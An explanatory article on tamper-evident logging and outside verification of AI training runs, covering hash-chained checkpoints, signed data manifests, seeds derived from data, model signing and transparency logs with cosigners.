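# Tamper-evident records and outside witnesses of AI training runs

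## What a training run leaves behind, and why it cannot be repeated

A tamper-evident record of an AI training run is a log that the developer keeps during training, designed so that any later change to an entry can be detected. Outside witnesses are people or organisations independent of the developer who watch the run or examine its traces. Both exist because a finished model is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers which texts it was trained on, how much computation it took, or whether someone added a hidden behaviour during training.

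With ordinary software, a sceptic can recompile the published source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the published program. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that with a large language model, someone who receives only the weights, only the code or only the data cannot confirm that the published procedure produced the published model. Training the model again would be the obvious test, but hardly anyone can do this for a large model, and in some cases no one can.

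### From random numbers to a finished model

Training starts from a network whose *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. The *trainer*, the party that runs the training and keeps the record, cuts its text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and feeds them to the network in batches. For each batch, the machines compute how badly the network predicted each next token and which direction each weight should move to improve the predictions. A procedure called the *optimizer* then adjusts all the weights slightly, completing one *step*.

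The optimizer also keeps running averages of its past adjustments. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, therefore write a step as a function of three things, the weights θ, the optimizer's internal state s and the batch d:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

A run is this one line repeated many thousands of times, and a change at any step carries forward into all the later ones.

The starting weights and the order of the data are set at random, using a generator that turns one starting number, the *seed*, into a long series of random-looking numbers. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) derived every random choice in their run from the seed 42. The run, which trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model, is the most ambitious attempt so far at training that strangers can check step by step. The team works for Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of untrusted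 machines, so they have a commercial interest in such checks.

Because machines fail, trainers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at one point in training, often with the optimizer's state. Runs often stop and restart. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of openly documented Swiss models, lists 130 separate segments for its 70-billion-parameter run, 65 of them in a single stage. Trainers also sometimes go back to an earlier point and discard the work done since. For the earlier version, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, tried a coarser number format that raised speed by about 26 per cent. After some 300 billion tokens the model's error jumped, so the team returned to an earlier point and continued in the old format. An honest history of the run includes the abandoned branch, even though it contributed nothing to the final weights.

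All this is *pretraining*, and it produces a model that predicts text. Next comes *fine-tuning* on examples of the answers the trainer wants, usually followed by *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program, a person or another model scores them, and the optimizer makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The lineage can branch here too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes more than ten specialised models that served as teachers for one student model.

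A training run leaves behind checkpoints, data files, code, settings, error curves, cluster logs, and the answers and scores from reinforcement learning. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the data, the settings and the series of checkpoints together a *training transcript*. Hatta's list of what determines a model is longer, and few trainers keep a record of everything on it. It includes compiler versions, the chip's design and driver, the wiring between machines, and the random numbers actually drawn, which depend on how the cluster scheduled its work as well as on the seed.

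### An invented run to reckon with

The run in this table is invented. Its round numbers make it possible to put a price on each method of checking.

| Quantity | Invented run |
|---|---|
| Parameters (weights) | 70 billion |
| Training data | 15 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per step | 15 million |
| Steps | 1,000,000 |
| Checkpoints | one every 1,000 steps, giving 1,000 segments |
| Storage | about 1 TB per checkpoint with optimizer state, about 1 PB in all |
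| Computation | about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations |

The storage figure assumes about 14 bytes per parameter, which covers a working copy, a more precise copy and two running averages. The last line uses the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion.

The numbers are realistic. The first Apertus 70B model was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, in 1.1 million steps on up to 4,096 chips. *Apertus 1.5* puts its training speed at roughly 750 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, the invented run takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or eight weeks on 4,096 chips, with a step every five seconds and a checkpoint about every 80 minutes.

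### Fixing a petabyte in a few bytes

No trainer will give a petabyte of material to everyone who asks, and most would prefer to share none of it. With cryptography, a trainer can make any later change to the material detectable without revealing its contents.

A *hash* is a short value that a fixed, public procedure computes from a file of any length. With SHA-256, a common procedure, the word "hello" gives 64 hexadecimal digits beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives 64 beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Whoever holds the hash of a 1 TB checkpoint can therefore recognise that checkpoint years later and detect a change of even one bit.

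A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Suppose the trainer signs the line "checkpoint 500 has the hash 2cf24dba…". Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody changes 500 to 501. A valid signature shows who signed the line, but the line may still be false.

A *commitment* fixes a piece of content now and keeps it hidden until later. Suppose a trainer must choose its seed before the run but prefers not to disclose it yet. If the seed is 42, publishing its hash alone would hide very little, since anyone could hash small whole numbers in turn until one matched. So the trainer hashes the seed together with a long random number and publishes the result. After the run it discloses both numbers, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check the published hash.

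A *Merkle tree* commits to many items with a single hash. For four checkpoints, A, B, C and D, the trainer hashes each one, hashes the values for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results into one value, the root. To show that C lies under a published root, the trainer supplies C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B, and the other side recomputes the root and checks that it matches. For the invented run's 1,000 checkpoints, this proof takes at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses the tree to settle disputes. Two parties who trained the same model and disagree about the result compare hashes from the root downwards to find the first checkpoint where they differ.

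### Why nobody simply trains it again

That procedure requires a second party that can repeat the whole training run, which is called *re-execution*. The most obvious obstacle is cost. The *verifier*, whoever checks the trainer's claims, would need another 5.6 million chip-hours for the invented run. Choi and colleagues observe that a government checking runs this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Even small models take a lot of computing to retrain. OPEN-1B was trained on 48 Nvidia H100 chips for 27.8 days, so a single H100 would need more than three and a half years. A mathematical proof of correct training would spare the verifier from repeating the run, but the trainer would have to do the extra computing to produce it. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof system that took 22 minutes for a single batch of 16 inputs on VGG-11, an old image-recognition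 network. These obstacles are all financial, so a verifier with enough money could overcome them.

Paying for a second run is not enough to reproduce the same weights, though. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives zero, because rounding removes the small number. Subtracting 10⁸ from itself first and then adding 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶. A graphics chip splits a long sum among many parallel units, and in the fastest mode it adds their contributions in whatever order the units finish. Different chip models also divide the work differently. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software version, the same seed and the software's deterministic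 settings switched on, and the results still diverged.

The differences also grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Two such models may do equally well on average but disagree on many individual questions.

This noise now appears reducible, though Choi and colleagues called it irreducible in 2023. For inference, which means running a finished model, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical outputs when the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work among chips are the same. For training, Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, describe bitwise repeatable runs as increasingly standard in industry. They report that repeatability reduces throughput by up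 to 37.9 per cent in the backward pass of attention, a computationally heavy part of training, and they recover some of that loss with better scheduling. *DeepSeek-V4* claims "minimal performance overhead" for its own deterministic software.

Repeatability on the trainer's own kind of machine is not enough for an outsider with different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues wanted results to match across Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors, so they had to prescribe the order of every sum, forbid a shortcut that multiplies and adds with a single rounding, set the very smallest numbers to zero everywhere and replace the makers' random-number generators. They also had to define the order of the data independently of the size of the cluster, because ordinary loading software changes the batches when a run resumes on a different number of machines. The result ran about five times slower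 than standard software on the same cluster of 48 chips, and the slowdown at 70 billion parameters is unknown.

A trainer can thus also pay to make rounding repeatable, but only before the run begins. After an ordinary run, nobody knows the order in which the chips added their numbers, and no amount of money can recover it later. The remaining option is to replay a few steps from a saved checkpoint and accept a close match.

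Hatta gives three other reasons why trainers cannot share a corpus: it may contain personal information, it may contain copyrighted work, or the trainer may have collected it under a legal exception that permits analysis but not redistribution. Trade secrecy is a further obstacle. These obstacles all concern permission, so a trainer could show a regulator under seal what it withholds from the public. Permission also changes over time. The Apertus team applied the opt-outs that website owners had declared by January 2025 to text from crawls of earlier years. A repeat run that respected the opt-outs of some later date would have to leave out part of the original data. If a file has been deleted, its hash can identify a surviving copy that someone finds, but if no copy survives, the file cannot be recovered from the hash.

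Reinforcement learning runs are the hardest to repeat, because the model generates its training data during the run. If rounding changes one token, the answer, its score and the resulting update change too. Interruptions can also affect what the model learns. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that restarting half-written answers from scratch would teach the model to be brief, since short answers more often finish before an interruption. If the model practised on a live website, or against another company's model that has since changed, a rerun cannot recreate their responses.

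Logs reduce this problem. DeepSeek's system saves each token as the model generates it, and keeps an ordered list of every command the model issued in its practice environments and its result. DeepSeek built these logs partly to recover from interruptions, and says that any past session can be reproduced from the list. A verifier with such a log could recompute the updates without the original environment, but would have to trust the trainer's record of the environment's responses and of any scores that came from outside.

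Hatta judges full reproducibility "difficult but not impossible". That seems fair when the obstacles are price and rounding, but it does not hold when a corpus has been deleted or a website has changed.

### Who is asking

A company that builds on released weights may ask whether anyone planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A novelist asks whether her book was in the training data. A regulator might ask whether the developer trained on texts about breaking into computers, and a rival state might ask whether the run stayed within the computation limit the two governments had agreed on.

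The rival state, the novelist and the company do not need the same quality of evidence. Choi and colleagues concede that any check using much less compute than the run itself will almost certainly miss a false account of the data if only a few items are wrong. The state can accept that because it cares about the bulk of the data, but the novelist can't, and neither can the company, since a backdoor may take only a handful of examples.

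The word "witness" has three meanings in this field. Operators of transparency logs, which are public lists that should only ever grow, use it for an independent party that checks that nothing has vanished from the list and then signs its current state. *Cosigner* is the clearer name. In everyday speech, a witness is a person who was there. For a training run, that person is an *auditor*, someone from outside the company who observes or examines the run. Cryptographers use "witness" for a piece of data that lets others check a claim. For Choi and colleagues, that data is the series of checkpoints; for Liu and Sharma, it is a signed chain of records about the training steps. Both are *evidence*, and the trainer produces them.

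## Hash-chained checkpoints and signed data manifests

A hash fixes the contents of one file, but the record of a training run also has to fix which checkpoint came from which, what data the machines read between checkpoints, and what program they ran. Trainers can do this with a *hash chain*, a list in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, and with a *data manifest*, a signed list of the training data that gives each item's hash and the order of use.

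### One entry per checkpoint

Suppose the trainer of the invented run adds an entry to the record at every checkpoint. Entry number i could take this form:

eᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ pᵢ ‖ cᵢ ‖ bᵢ ‖ kᵢ)

H is SHA-256, and ‖ means concatenation. Once an outsider holds eᵢ, each field rules out a different kind of later change.

| Field | Content | Later change it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| eᵢ₋₁ | Hash of the previous entry | Deleting, inserting or reordering earlier entries |
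| i | Number of the entry | Presenting an entry as if it came from another point in the run |
| pᵢ | Hash of the checkpoint where the segment started | Claiming that the segment continued from a different checkpoint |
| cᵢ | Hash of the checkpoint where it ended | Replacing the saved weights or optimizer state |
| bᵢ | Merkle root of the segment's 1,000 batches, in order | Swapping, dropping or reordering the declared data |
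| kᵢ | Hash of the code and settings | Claiming a different program or learning rate |

Entry 0 has no predecessor, so the trainer can put the hash of the initial weights and the root of the data manifest where the previous entry's hash would go. This ties the chain to a particular run from the start.

If somebody alters one bit of checkpoint 500, c₅₀₀ changes, and so do e₅₀₀ and all 500 entry hashes after it. A verifier who recorded only e₁₀₀₀ at the end of the run will find a mismatch. The 1,000 entry hashes take up 32 KB and cover about 1 PB of checkpoints. The fields a verifier needs to recompute the hashes add roughly 140 KB.

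The formula has separate fields for the previous entry and the starting checkpoint because the order of events can differ from the ancestry of the model. An abandoned branch of 300 billion tokens, like the one in the Apertus run, would fill 20 entries in the invented run. The chain keeps all 20, and the next entry lists an older checkpoint as its start. A verifier can follow the p fields backwards from the final model to find the branch that produced it, and follow the e fields to see everything the trainer recorded, including the abandoned branch. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends a simpler version of this link, in which each checkpoint lists the previous checkpoint and the training data as its "ingredients".

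A hash chain that only the trainer holds proves very little. Computing a hash requires no secret, so a trainer who alters checkpoint 500 can recompute the rest of the chain in a fraction of a second. The trainer can also cut off the end, because the first 800 entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain. Other people can detect these changes only if one of them received the later hashes before the change, which is the purpose of public logs and timestamps.

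Hashing the checkpoints takes more work than chaining them. Assuming one processor core hashes 1 GB per second, hashing a 1 TB checkpoint takes about 17 of the 80 minutes between checkpoints. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends hashing each file of a large model separately, and portions of files in extremely large models, so that many processors can work at once. If the checkpoint is split across 4,096 chips, each share is about 250 MB, which one core could hash in a quarter of a second. A Merkle tree then combines the hashes into one.

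### What the manifest lists

Before training, the trainer downloads raw files, extracts and cleans the text, removes duplicates and unwanted pages, splits the rest into tokens and packs the tokens into batches. The trainer can hash the data at any of these stages, and the choice determines what can later be verified from the record.

Hashes of the raw files help answer questions about origin, such as which web crawl a page came from and when. But cleaning may discard much of a crawl, so a page's presence in the raw files does not show that the model was trained on it. Hashes of the cleaned documents suit a novelist looking for her book, because each document has its own hash. She would need the trainer's exact cleaned version, since even a different line break changes the hash. A verifier who wants to replay a training step needs hashes of the token batches, which are the data the optimizer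 actually used. By that stage, the novel may be split across many batches and joined to fragments of other texts.

To answer all these questions, a trainer has to hash the data at all three levels and record the programs that convert each level to the next. A verifier can then take a sample of raw files, run the cleaning program and compare the output with the next list. This is far easier than repeating a training step, because ordinary text processing gives the same bytes on any machine. A filter that uses a neural network to judge quality is one exception, because a rounding difference could change whether it keeps a borderline page.

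C2PA's guidance is also layered. It describes separate manifests for the training, test and evaluation portions of a data set, and allows manifests for the small batches used in training. It covers both because an attacker can corrupt a model by tampering with how the trainer divides the data, or even with the order in which it reaches the model. For compressed data, the manifest of the unpacked file can name the compressed file as an ingredient, so a user can trace one to the other.

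The hashes and proofs are manageable in size. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the invented run has 15 billion documents. Their hashes take up 480 GB, and a single 32-byte Merkle root commits to all of them. A binary tree with 34 levels of branching can hold 17 billion items, so proving that a document is on the list takes about 34 hashes, or 1.1 KB. The hashes of the million batches take up only 32 MB.

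Proving that a document is not on the list takes more preparation. The trainer can build a second tree with the same hashes sorted in numerical order. After a verifier has checked once that the whole list is sorted, the trainer can prove that a document is absent by showing the two neighbouring hashes that its hash would fall between. The proof covers only that exact text, so the list could still include a copy with one comma changed.

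If the trainer publishes plain hashes, anyone with a copy of the novel can hash it and check whether the result is on the list, and a competitor could do the same with millions of web pages. To prevent this, the trainer joins a random number, called a *salt*, to each document before hashing, as with a hidden seed. To open one entry later, the trainer discloses that document and its salt, and the other entries stay hidden. The trainer doesn't need to store 15 billion salts, because a keyed hash can derive each one from a single master key and the document's number.

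Salting gives control back to the trainer, because the novelist can no longer search the list herself and has to ask the trainer to open an entry. The sorted list also stops working, since nobody without the salts can compute where a document's hash would fall. A trainer could give the master key to a regulator under seal, which would restore both checks for the regulator alone. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the whole transcript, in which the trainer might disclose only hashes of the data and weights and supply the full files on a secure cluster when a check requires them.

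### Deriving the seed from the data

A trainer who can choose the initial weights or the order of the data after the fact can invent a false training history for a real model. In the simplest version, the trainer claims that the finished weights were the random starting weights and reports zero training steps. A more careful forger chooses starting weights that look random but are close to the finished model. Choi and colleagues note that statistical checks for randomness are too loose to prevent this. A forger who knows the current weights can also write artificial documents, or reorder real ones, so that the next update moves the model in a chosen direction.

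Their remedy makes the seed depend on the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

The trainer hashes each document, joins the hashes in a fixed order, adds a freely chosen 32-bit number and hashes the result to get a seed. Two public generators then turn the seed into the initial weights and a shuffled order for the documents. The trainer keeps the last documents in that order out of training and uses them to measure the model's error, so the trainer does not choose the test material. A verifier who has the document hashes but not the documents can recompute the seed and check the declared starting weights and order against it.

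To write a document that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger must know the weights. The forger cannot know them while still writing, because the seed depends on every document in the data set, and any edit changes the starting weights and the order of the data. Choi and colleagues argue, without a proof, that finding a seed that happens to lead to a given finished model is infeasible for large networks. The argument would not hold for a model with a single linear layer, which ends up near the same weights from almost any start.

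The trainer can still choose among about 4.3 billion seeds by varying the number r, which is included so that honest trainers can run several experiments on the same data. Suppose a trainer wants three particular documents to fall in the last hundredth of the run, where they might leave a stronger trace. One seed in a million puts them there by chance, so several thousand of the permitted seeds would work. The trainer can get more attempts by changing a comma in the data. The scheme therefore stops a trainer from steering a whole run towards chosen weights, but not from making small adjustments to the positions of a few documents.

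OPEN-1B uses a fixed seed, 42, which is so conventional that hardly anyone would suspect the model's makers of searching for it. But the seed does not depend on the data, so a dishonest trainer using a fixed seed could compute the initial weights first and choose the documents afterwards.

Honest trainers also have to fix the data set before the first step. Choi and colleagues extend the method to data that arrives in instalments, with a new seed for each, provided that every instalment is large enough to make guessing an order infeasible. They say the method does not apply to reinforcement learning. A trainer can still record the model's answers and their scores in the chain once they exist, but cannot derive the seed from them beforehand. A correct seed does not show that the machines followed the resulting order or that they read no other data. To check the order, Choi and colleagues propose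 testing what each checkpoint has memorized.

### Who writes the entries and who holds the key

Several groups have built working systems for records like these, and they differ mainly in how much they leave to the trainer.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) rely almost entirely on the trainer. They built a small Python library that writes to a file events such as the start of fine-tuning, each saved checkpoint and each evaluation. The library hashes each event together with the previous hash, starting from the fixed word "GENESIS". A checking function recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that does not match. Trainers who use Hugging Face's popular training software can attach the library with a few lines of code.

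The same chain holds human decisions. A manager types an approval, a waiver or a formal statement at the command line, with a name and a reason, and the entry goes into the chain alongside the technical events. A bank might need to know who approved the version of its chatbot that gave a customer bad mortgage advice, and it can't learn that from a hash of the weights. But the hash preserves whatever the person typed, including a reason made up after the decision.

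The technical entries have gaps too. Hashes of the data sets are optional. The wider design includes checksums for models, but the fields the paper names for the prototype's training events are settings, results and an output folder, and a folder's name does not show whether its contents have changed. The paper mentions signatures and outside timestamps as possible additions, so in the prototype anyone with write access to the file can edit an event and recompute the chain. Ojewale and colleagues report "modest overhead" but give no measurement. Their library could help an organisation reconstruct its own decisions, but it would not persuade someone who distrusts that organisation.

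Model signing combines hashing with a signing key. In April 2025 Google announced the first stable version of a signing library developed with Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, as part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The publisher's software hashes each file of the model and signs a list of the hashes. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the method works with any model format. After downloading the model, a user recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. Someone who needs only some of the files can check those alone.

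The publisher can sign with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, a free service that issues short-lived certificates tied to a login. CoSAI favours short-lived certificates because anyone who steals a long-lived key can sign malicious files with it. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which makes model signing the most widely used of the systems here. Neither CoSAI nor Google reports how long signing takes.

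A model signature shows only that a named party vouches that these are the right files. CoSAI distinguishes this from a provenance claim, in which the signer also states the process and inputs that produced the model, and says that the library should support signed provenance in future releases. An insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing at both points. Nvidia describes signing as part of its publishing process, and a signature made there cannot reveal earlier tampering. Google acknowledges the same limit, saying that its guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

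In both designs, the party under scrutiny writes the record and controls any key. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, consider this a particular problem for a *bill of materials*, a list of a product's components. Since nobody can confirm a model's list by retraining, they conclude that a trusted system or third party has to certify each step as it happens.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) gives that role to the platform that runs the training. Users can only upload a data set, a model and settings, because the platform accepts no outside code. A worker process trains the model in a sealed container and records the software environment. It hashes all inputs and outputs with SHA-256 and writes the hashes into a signed record in the format of in-toto, a framework for documenting the steps of software production. It also signs a bill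 of materials that refers to this record. Verifiers can upload either document, or a single file, to check whether the signatures and hashes match.

On one computer with a consumer graphics card, producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231, so its share of the total time fell from about 3 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent. The time hardly changed because longer training does not make the files larger. A big model has far bigger files, so these figures are little help in estimating the time for the invented run. The record covers only the beginning and end of a job, not the checkpoints in between, and the group leaves linking several records into one lineage to future work.

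The platform's assurance depends on running only approved TensorFlow jobs that classify tabular or image data or predict values from it. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept this limit because a user who could run any code during training could also falsify the record. A laboratory that rewrites its training software every week could not work under these rules.

The platform signs everything with a single key pair that it manages. If a regulator ran the platform, the trainer could not forge a record without breaking into it, and the group suggests the backing of a consumer protection agency. If the trainer ran it, the signature would be no better evidence than the trainer's own word. For wider use, the group proposes that each approved organisation hold its own key, perhaps in a secure hardware module. That would limit the damage from one stolen key, but the party under scrutiny would again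 be signing its own records.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses a different method to keep the signing key away from the trainer's staff. The training program runs in a protected area of the processor, which generates the key. A small program beside the training job hashes all its inputs and outputs. After each operation, such as cleaning the data or fine-tuning the model, it signs a record that contains the hashes of the records for all the inputs. A verifier can therefore start from a finished model and trace back through every recorded operation. This lineage, which AIBoMGen lacks, can branch because one record can list several inputs.

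In preliminary tests, the system added less than 8 per cent to training time when the team fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. Most of the extra time went into producing the records. At 8 per cent, the invented run would need about 450,000 more chip-hours, but the tests were far too small to show whether that share would hold at such a scale. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly, that the operators of the log and the verifiers are honest, and that nobody attacks the machines physically. Support for graphics chips, which do most of the computation in training, was still incomplete. All three researchers work at Intel, whose processors provide the protected area in their prototype.

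Aguirre and Millet's system, AICert, used a security chip on the computer's motherboard to tie the inputs of a run to the resulting weights. It worked only for fine-tuning, and when they described it, no third party had audited it.

### Hashing the wrong bytes

An honest trainer's record can fail verification if the hashes depend on details that don't affect training. For example, if the hashed settings file includes the name of the output folder and the time of day, two otherwise identical segments get different hashes, and a verifier who repeats one of them sees a false mismatch. False mismatches also occur when software writes the same settings in a different order, or when a compression program puts the date into the file. After enough false alarms, people stop investigating mismatches. The trainer can prevent them by removing such details and converting the rest to one agreed form before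 hashing, as CoSAI recommends for its signed lists.

Leaving something important out of a hash is more dangerous. If the checkpoint hash covers the weights but omits the optimizer's running averages, a trainer can later supply different averages, and nobody can replay the next segment faithfully. If the settings file refers to "the latest version" of a library, its hash stays the same when the library changes.

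Joining fields before hashing can also leave room for tampering. If a program simply joins the digits, step 12 followed by batch 3 and step 1 followed by batch 23 both become "123", so two different histories would have the same hash. Giving every field a fixed length, or recording each field's length, removes the ambiguity. The seed formula of Choi and colleagues avoids it because every document hash has the same length.

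The time of hashing also matters. If a trainer's software hashes a data file on Monday and the cluster reads it on Tuesday, someone can replace the file overnight. AIBoMGen hashes its files after training ends, which works only if nobody else can write to the container in the meantime. It is safest to hash the data as it is read, when the program that feeds a batch to the network can hash the same bytes in memory.

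### From the last checkpoint to the released model

The last checkpoint of the invented run takes up about 1 TB, but the version that users download contains only the weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The two have different hashes even though nobody has tampered with either. To connect them, the trainer has to add an entry for the export that records the checkpoint's hash, the conversion program and the hash of the released files.

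A verifier with access to the checkpoint can repeat the rounding exactly, since rounding a number to a shorter format by a fixed rule has only one correct result. If the trainer hashes the weights and the optimizer state as separate branches of a Merkle tree, it can also show that certain weights belong to the last checkpoint without handing over the optimizer state.

Most users run an altered copy of the model. A *quantised* copy stores each weight in fewer bits, which shrinks the 140 GB to 35 GB at four bits per weight. A *merged* model combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Either change gives every file a new hash, so comparing it with the trainer's published hash shows only that the files differ. CoSAI therefore asks for a new signature after every such change. For a quantised copy, the entry should name the original, the program and any sample texts that the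 program used to choose its rounding. For a merged model, it should name all the parents and their proportions. A verifier who has the inputs can repeat either operation with little compute.

Fine-tuning is training, so it needs its own chain, with the base model's hash as the starting checkpoint. C2PA asks for the base model and the fine-tuning data to be listed as ingredients. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that is useless without the base model. C2PA permits two descriptions of the combination. One treats the adapter as a fine-tuned model with the base among its ingredients, but readers have to know that they need both. The other lists the adapter and the base as two models working together, which is clearer but names the base twice. C2PA has no guidance yet for other groups of models that work together.

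In *distillation*, a new model is trained on the answers of an older one and need not inherit any of its weights. DeepSeek-V4 is an example. Comparing the two models' weights would not reveal this ancestry, so the new model's data manifest has to record it and should state which model generated each answer.

The people who make these copies often have no connection to the original trainer. Google describes at least three stages in building an application, often carried out at different companies. One team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it, and a third builds it into a product. The original trainer cannot sign for the later stages. If one participant publishes an unsigned copy, the documented lineage ends there, and a later signature can only show who passed the copy on. A participant who signs may still name the wrong base model, and a verifier cannot detect this in a fine-tuned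 model with a quick recalculation.

All these comparisons require the file itself. Someone who uses a model through a website or an API receives only its answers and so cannot hash the model. Aguirre and Millet point out that a provider could have an auditor certify one model and then deploy a different one, and users would have no way to tell.

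## Publishing training events in a transparency log

A trainer who keeps a hash chain private can rebuild it after any change, so the trainer has to share the hashes during the run. The trainer can share them with many readers at once through a *transparency log*, an append-only public list built so that readers can catch its operator removing, changing or hiding entries.

### From linked timestamps to public logs

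*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a digital equivalent of the inventor's laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make a late insertion hard to hide. A client sends the hash of a document to a timestamping service. The service signs a certificate that contains the hash, the time, a serial number and data from the previous certificate, and later tells the client who made the next request. Anyone who doubts the date can ask that next client for her certificate, which must contain the disputed hash, and then go on to the client after her. A dishonest service cannot insert a document between certificates it has already issued.

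The central time-stamping service could still invent a series of fake clients so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it. The real clients also have to keep their certificates and answer enquiries years later. Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. The document's hash selects k users at random, and each of them signs the time. If half of all users were corrupt and k were 40, a forger would have to try about a trillion versions of the document before the hash selected only corrupt users.

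Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed an untrusted operator and tried to make checking the log efficient. They estimated that with a hash chain, proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. With their *history tree*, a Merkle tree that can grow, the same proof took 3 KB. The invented run's chain takes up less than 200 KB, so a single run does not need a tree, but a log shared by many trainers does.

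The best-known logs of this kind hold website certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. A company that issues a bank's certificate to the wrong person lets that person impersonate the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers enter their certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify version 2.0 of the system in *RFC 9162*, which replaces RFC 6962. They note that the same mechanism could log any kind of binary data.

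### An eight-entry log worked by hand

Suppose a log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, from a very short training run. They record the start, two checkpoints, a change of settings, a third checkpoint, a rollback to the second, another checkpoint and the end. The operator builds a Merkle tree over them:

```
                   R8
             /            \
          h03              h47
         /    \           /    \
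      h01      h23     h45      h67
      / \      / \     / \      / \
    h0   h1  h2   h3 h4   h5  h6   h7
```

The digits in a hash's label show which entries it covers, so h47 covers entries 4 to 7. The operator signs the root, R8, together with the number of entries and the time, to produce a *tree head*. RFC 9162 adds the byte 0x00 before an entry and 0x01 before a pair of hashes, then hashes the result. Without these different prefixes, someone could pass off the joined hashes h0 and h1 as an entry.

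An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry lies under a published root. For the rollback, entry 5, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes, h4, h67 and h03. The reader then computes:

- h5 = H(entry 5)
- h45 = H(h4 ‖ h5)
- h47 = H(h45 ‖ h67)
- R8 = H(h03 ‖ h47)

If the last value matches the root in the tree head, the entry is in the log.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still contains a shorter one unchanged. Suppose a reader saved the tree head when the log had six entries and the root was R6 = H(h03 ‖ h45). The operator supplies h03, h45 and h67. The reader recomputes R6 from h03 and h45, then computes H(h03 ‖ H(h45 ‖ h67)) and compares it with R8. If both roots match, the first six entries are the same in both versions.

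If the operator has meanwhile replaced the rollback with an ordinary checkpoint, both h5 and h45 have changed. Neither version of h45 passes both comparisons, because the old one gives the wrong new root and the new one gives the wrong R6. To pass both, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

The reader needs only 96 bytes of hashes for this check and doesn't need to see any entries. In a log with a billion entries, a consistency proof takes at most 31 hashes, which is less than 1 KB.

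Some questions have no such short proof. Someone has to read every entry in a log to count the rollbacks or confirm that a particular run is missing. In its description of these data structures, Google expects users' own software to do the quick checks and a few dedicated organisations to download the whole data set.

### Showing different histories to different people

An operator could keep two versions of the log and sign tree heads for both. The regulator's version might leave out a change of data that appears in the public one. Each version would pass every inclusion and consistency check made within it. Showing different histories to different people is called *equivocation*. Laurie and colleagues concede that it defeats the checks in their standard and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

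*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2025) uses "non-equivocation" in a narrower sense, to mean that two different sequences of entries cannot end in the same final hash, and proves this property. An operator whose log has this property can still give one final hash to the regulator and another to the public.

Readers can expose equivocation by comparing tree heads. If a regulator and a journalist hold signed heads for the same number of entries but with different roots, the two signatures prove misconduct. If the numbers differ, they can demand a consistency proof, which an equivocating operator cannot produce. Crosby and Wallach require everyone who submits an entry to immediately pass the resulting tree head to independent checkers. Each head needs at least one checker, because an operator who knows that nobody will examine a head can safely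 tamper with the entries it covers.

Such comparisons work only if the readers find each other. *Cosigners* make the comparison in advance. Each cosigner stores the last tree head it signed. When there is a new head, it asks the operator for a consistency proof and signs the head only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any head that has too few cosignatures. A cosigner doesn't read the entries, so its signature is not evidence that they are true.

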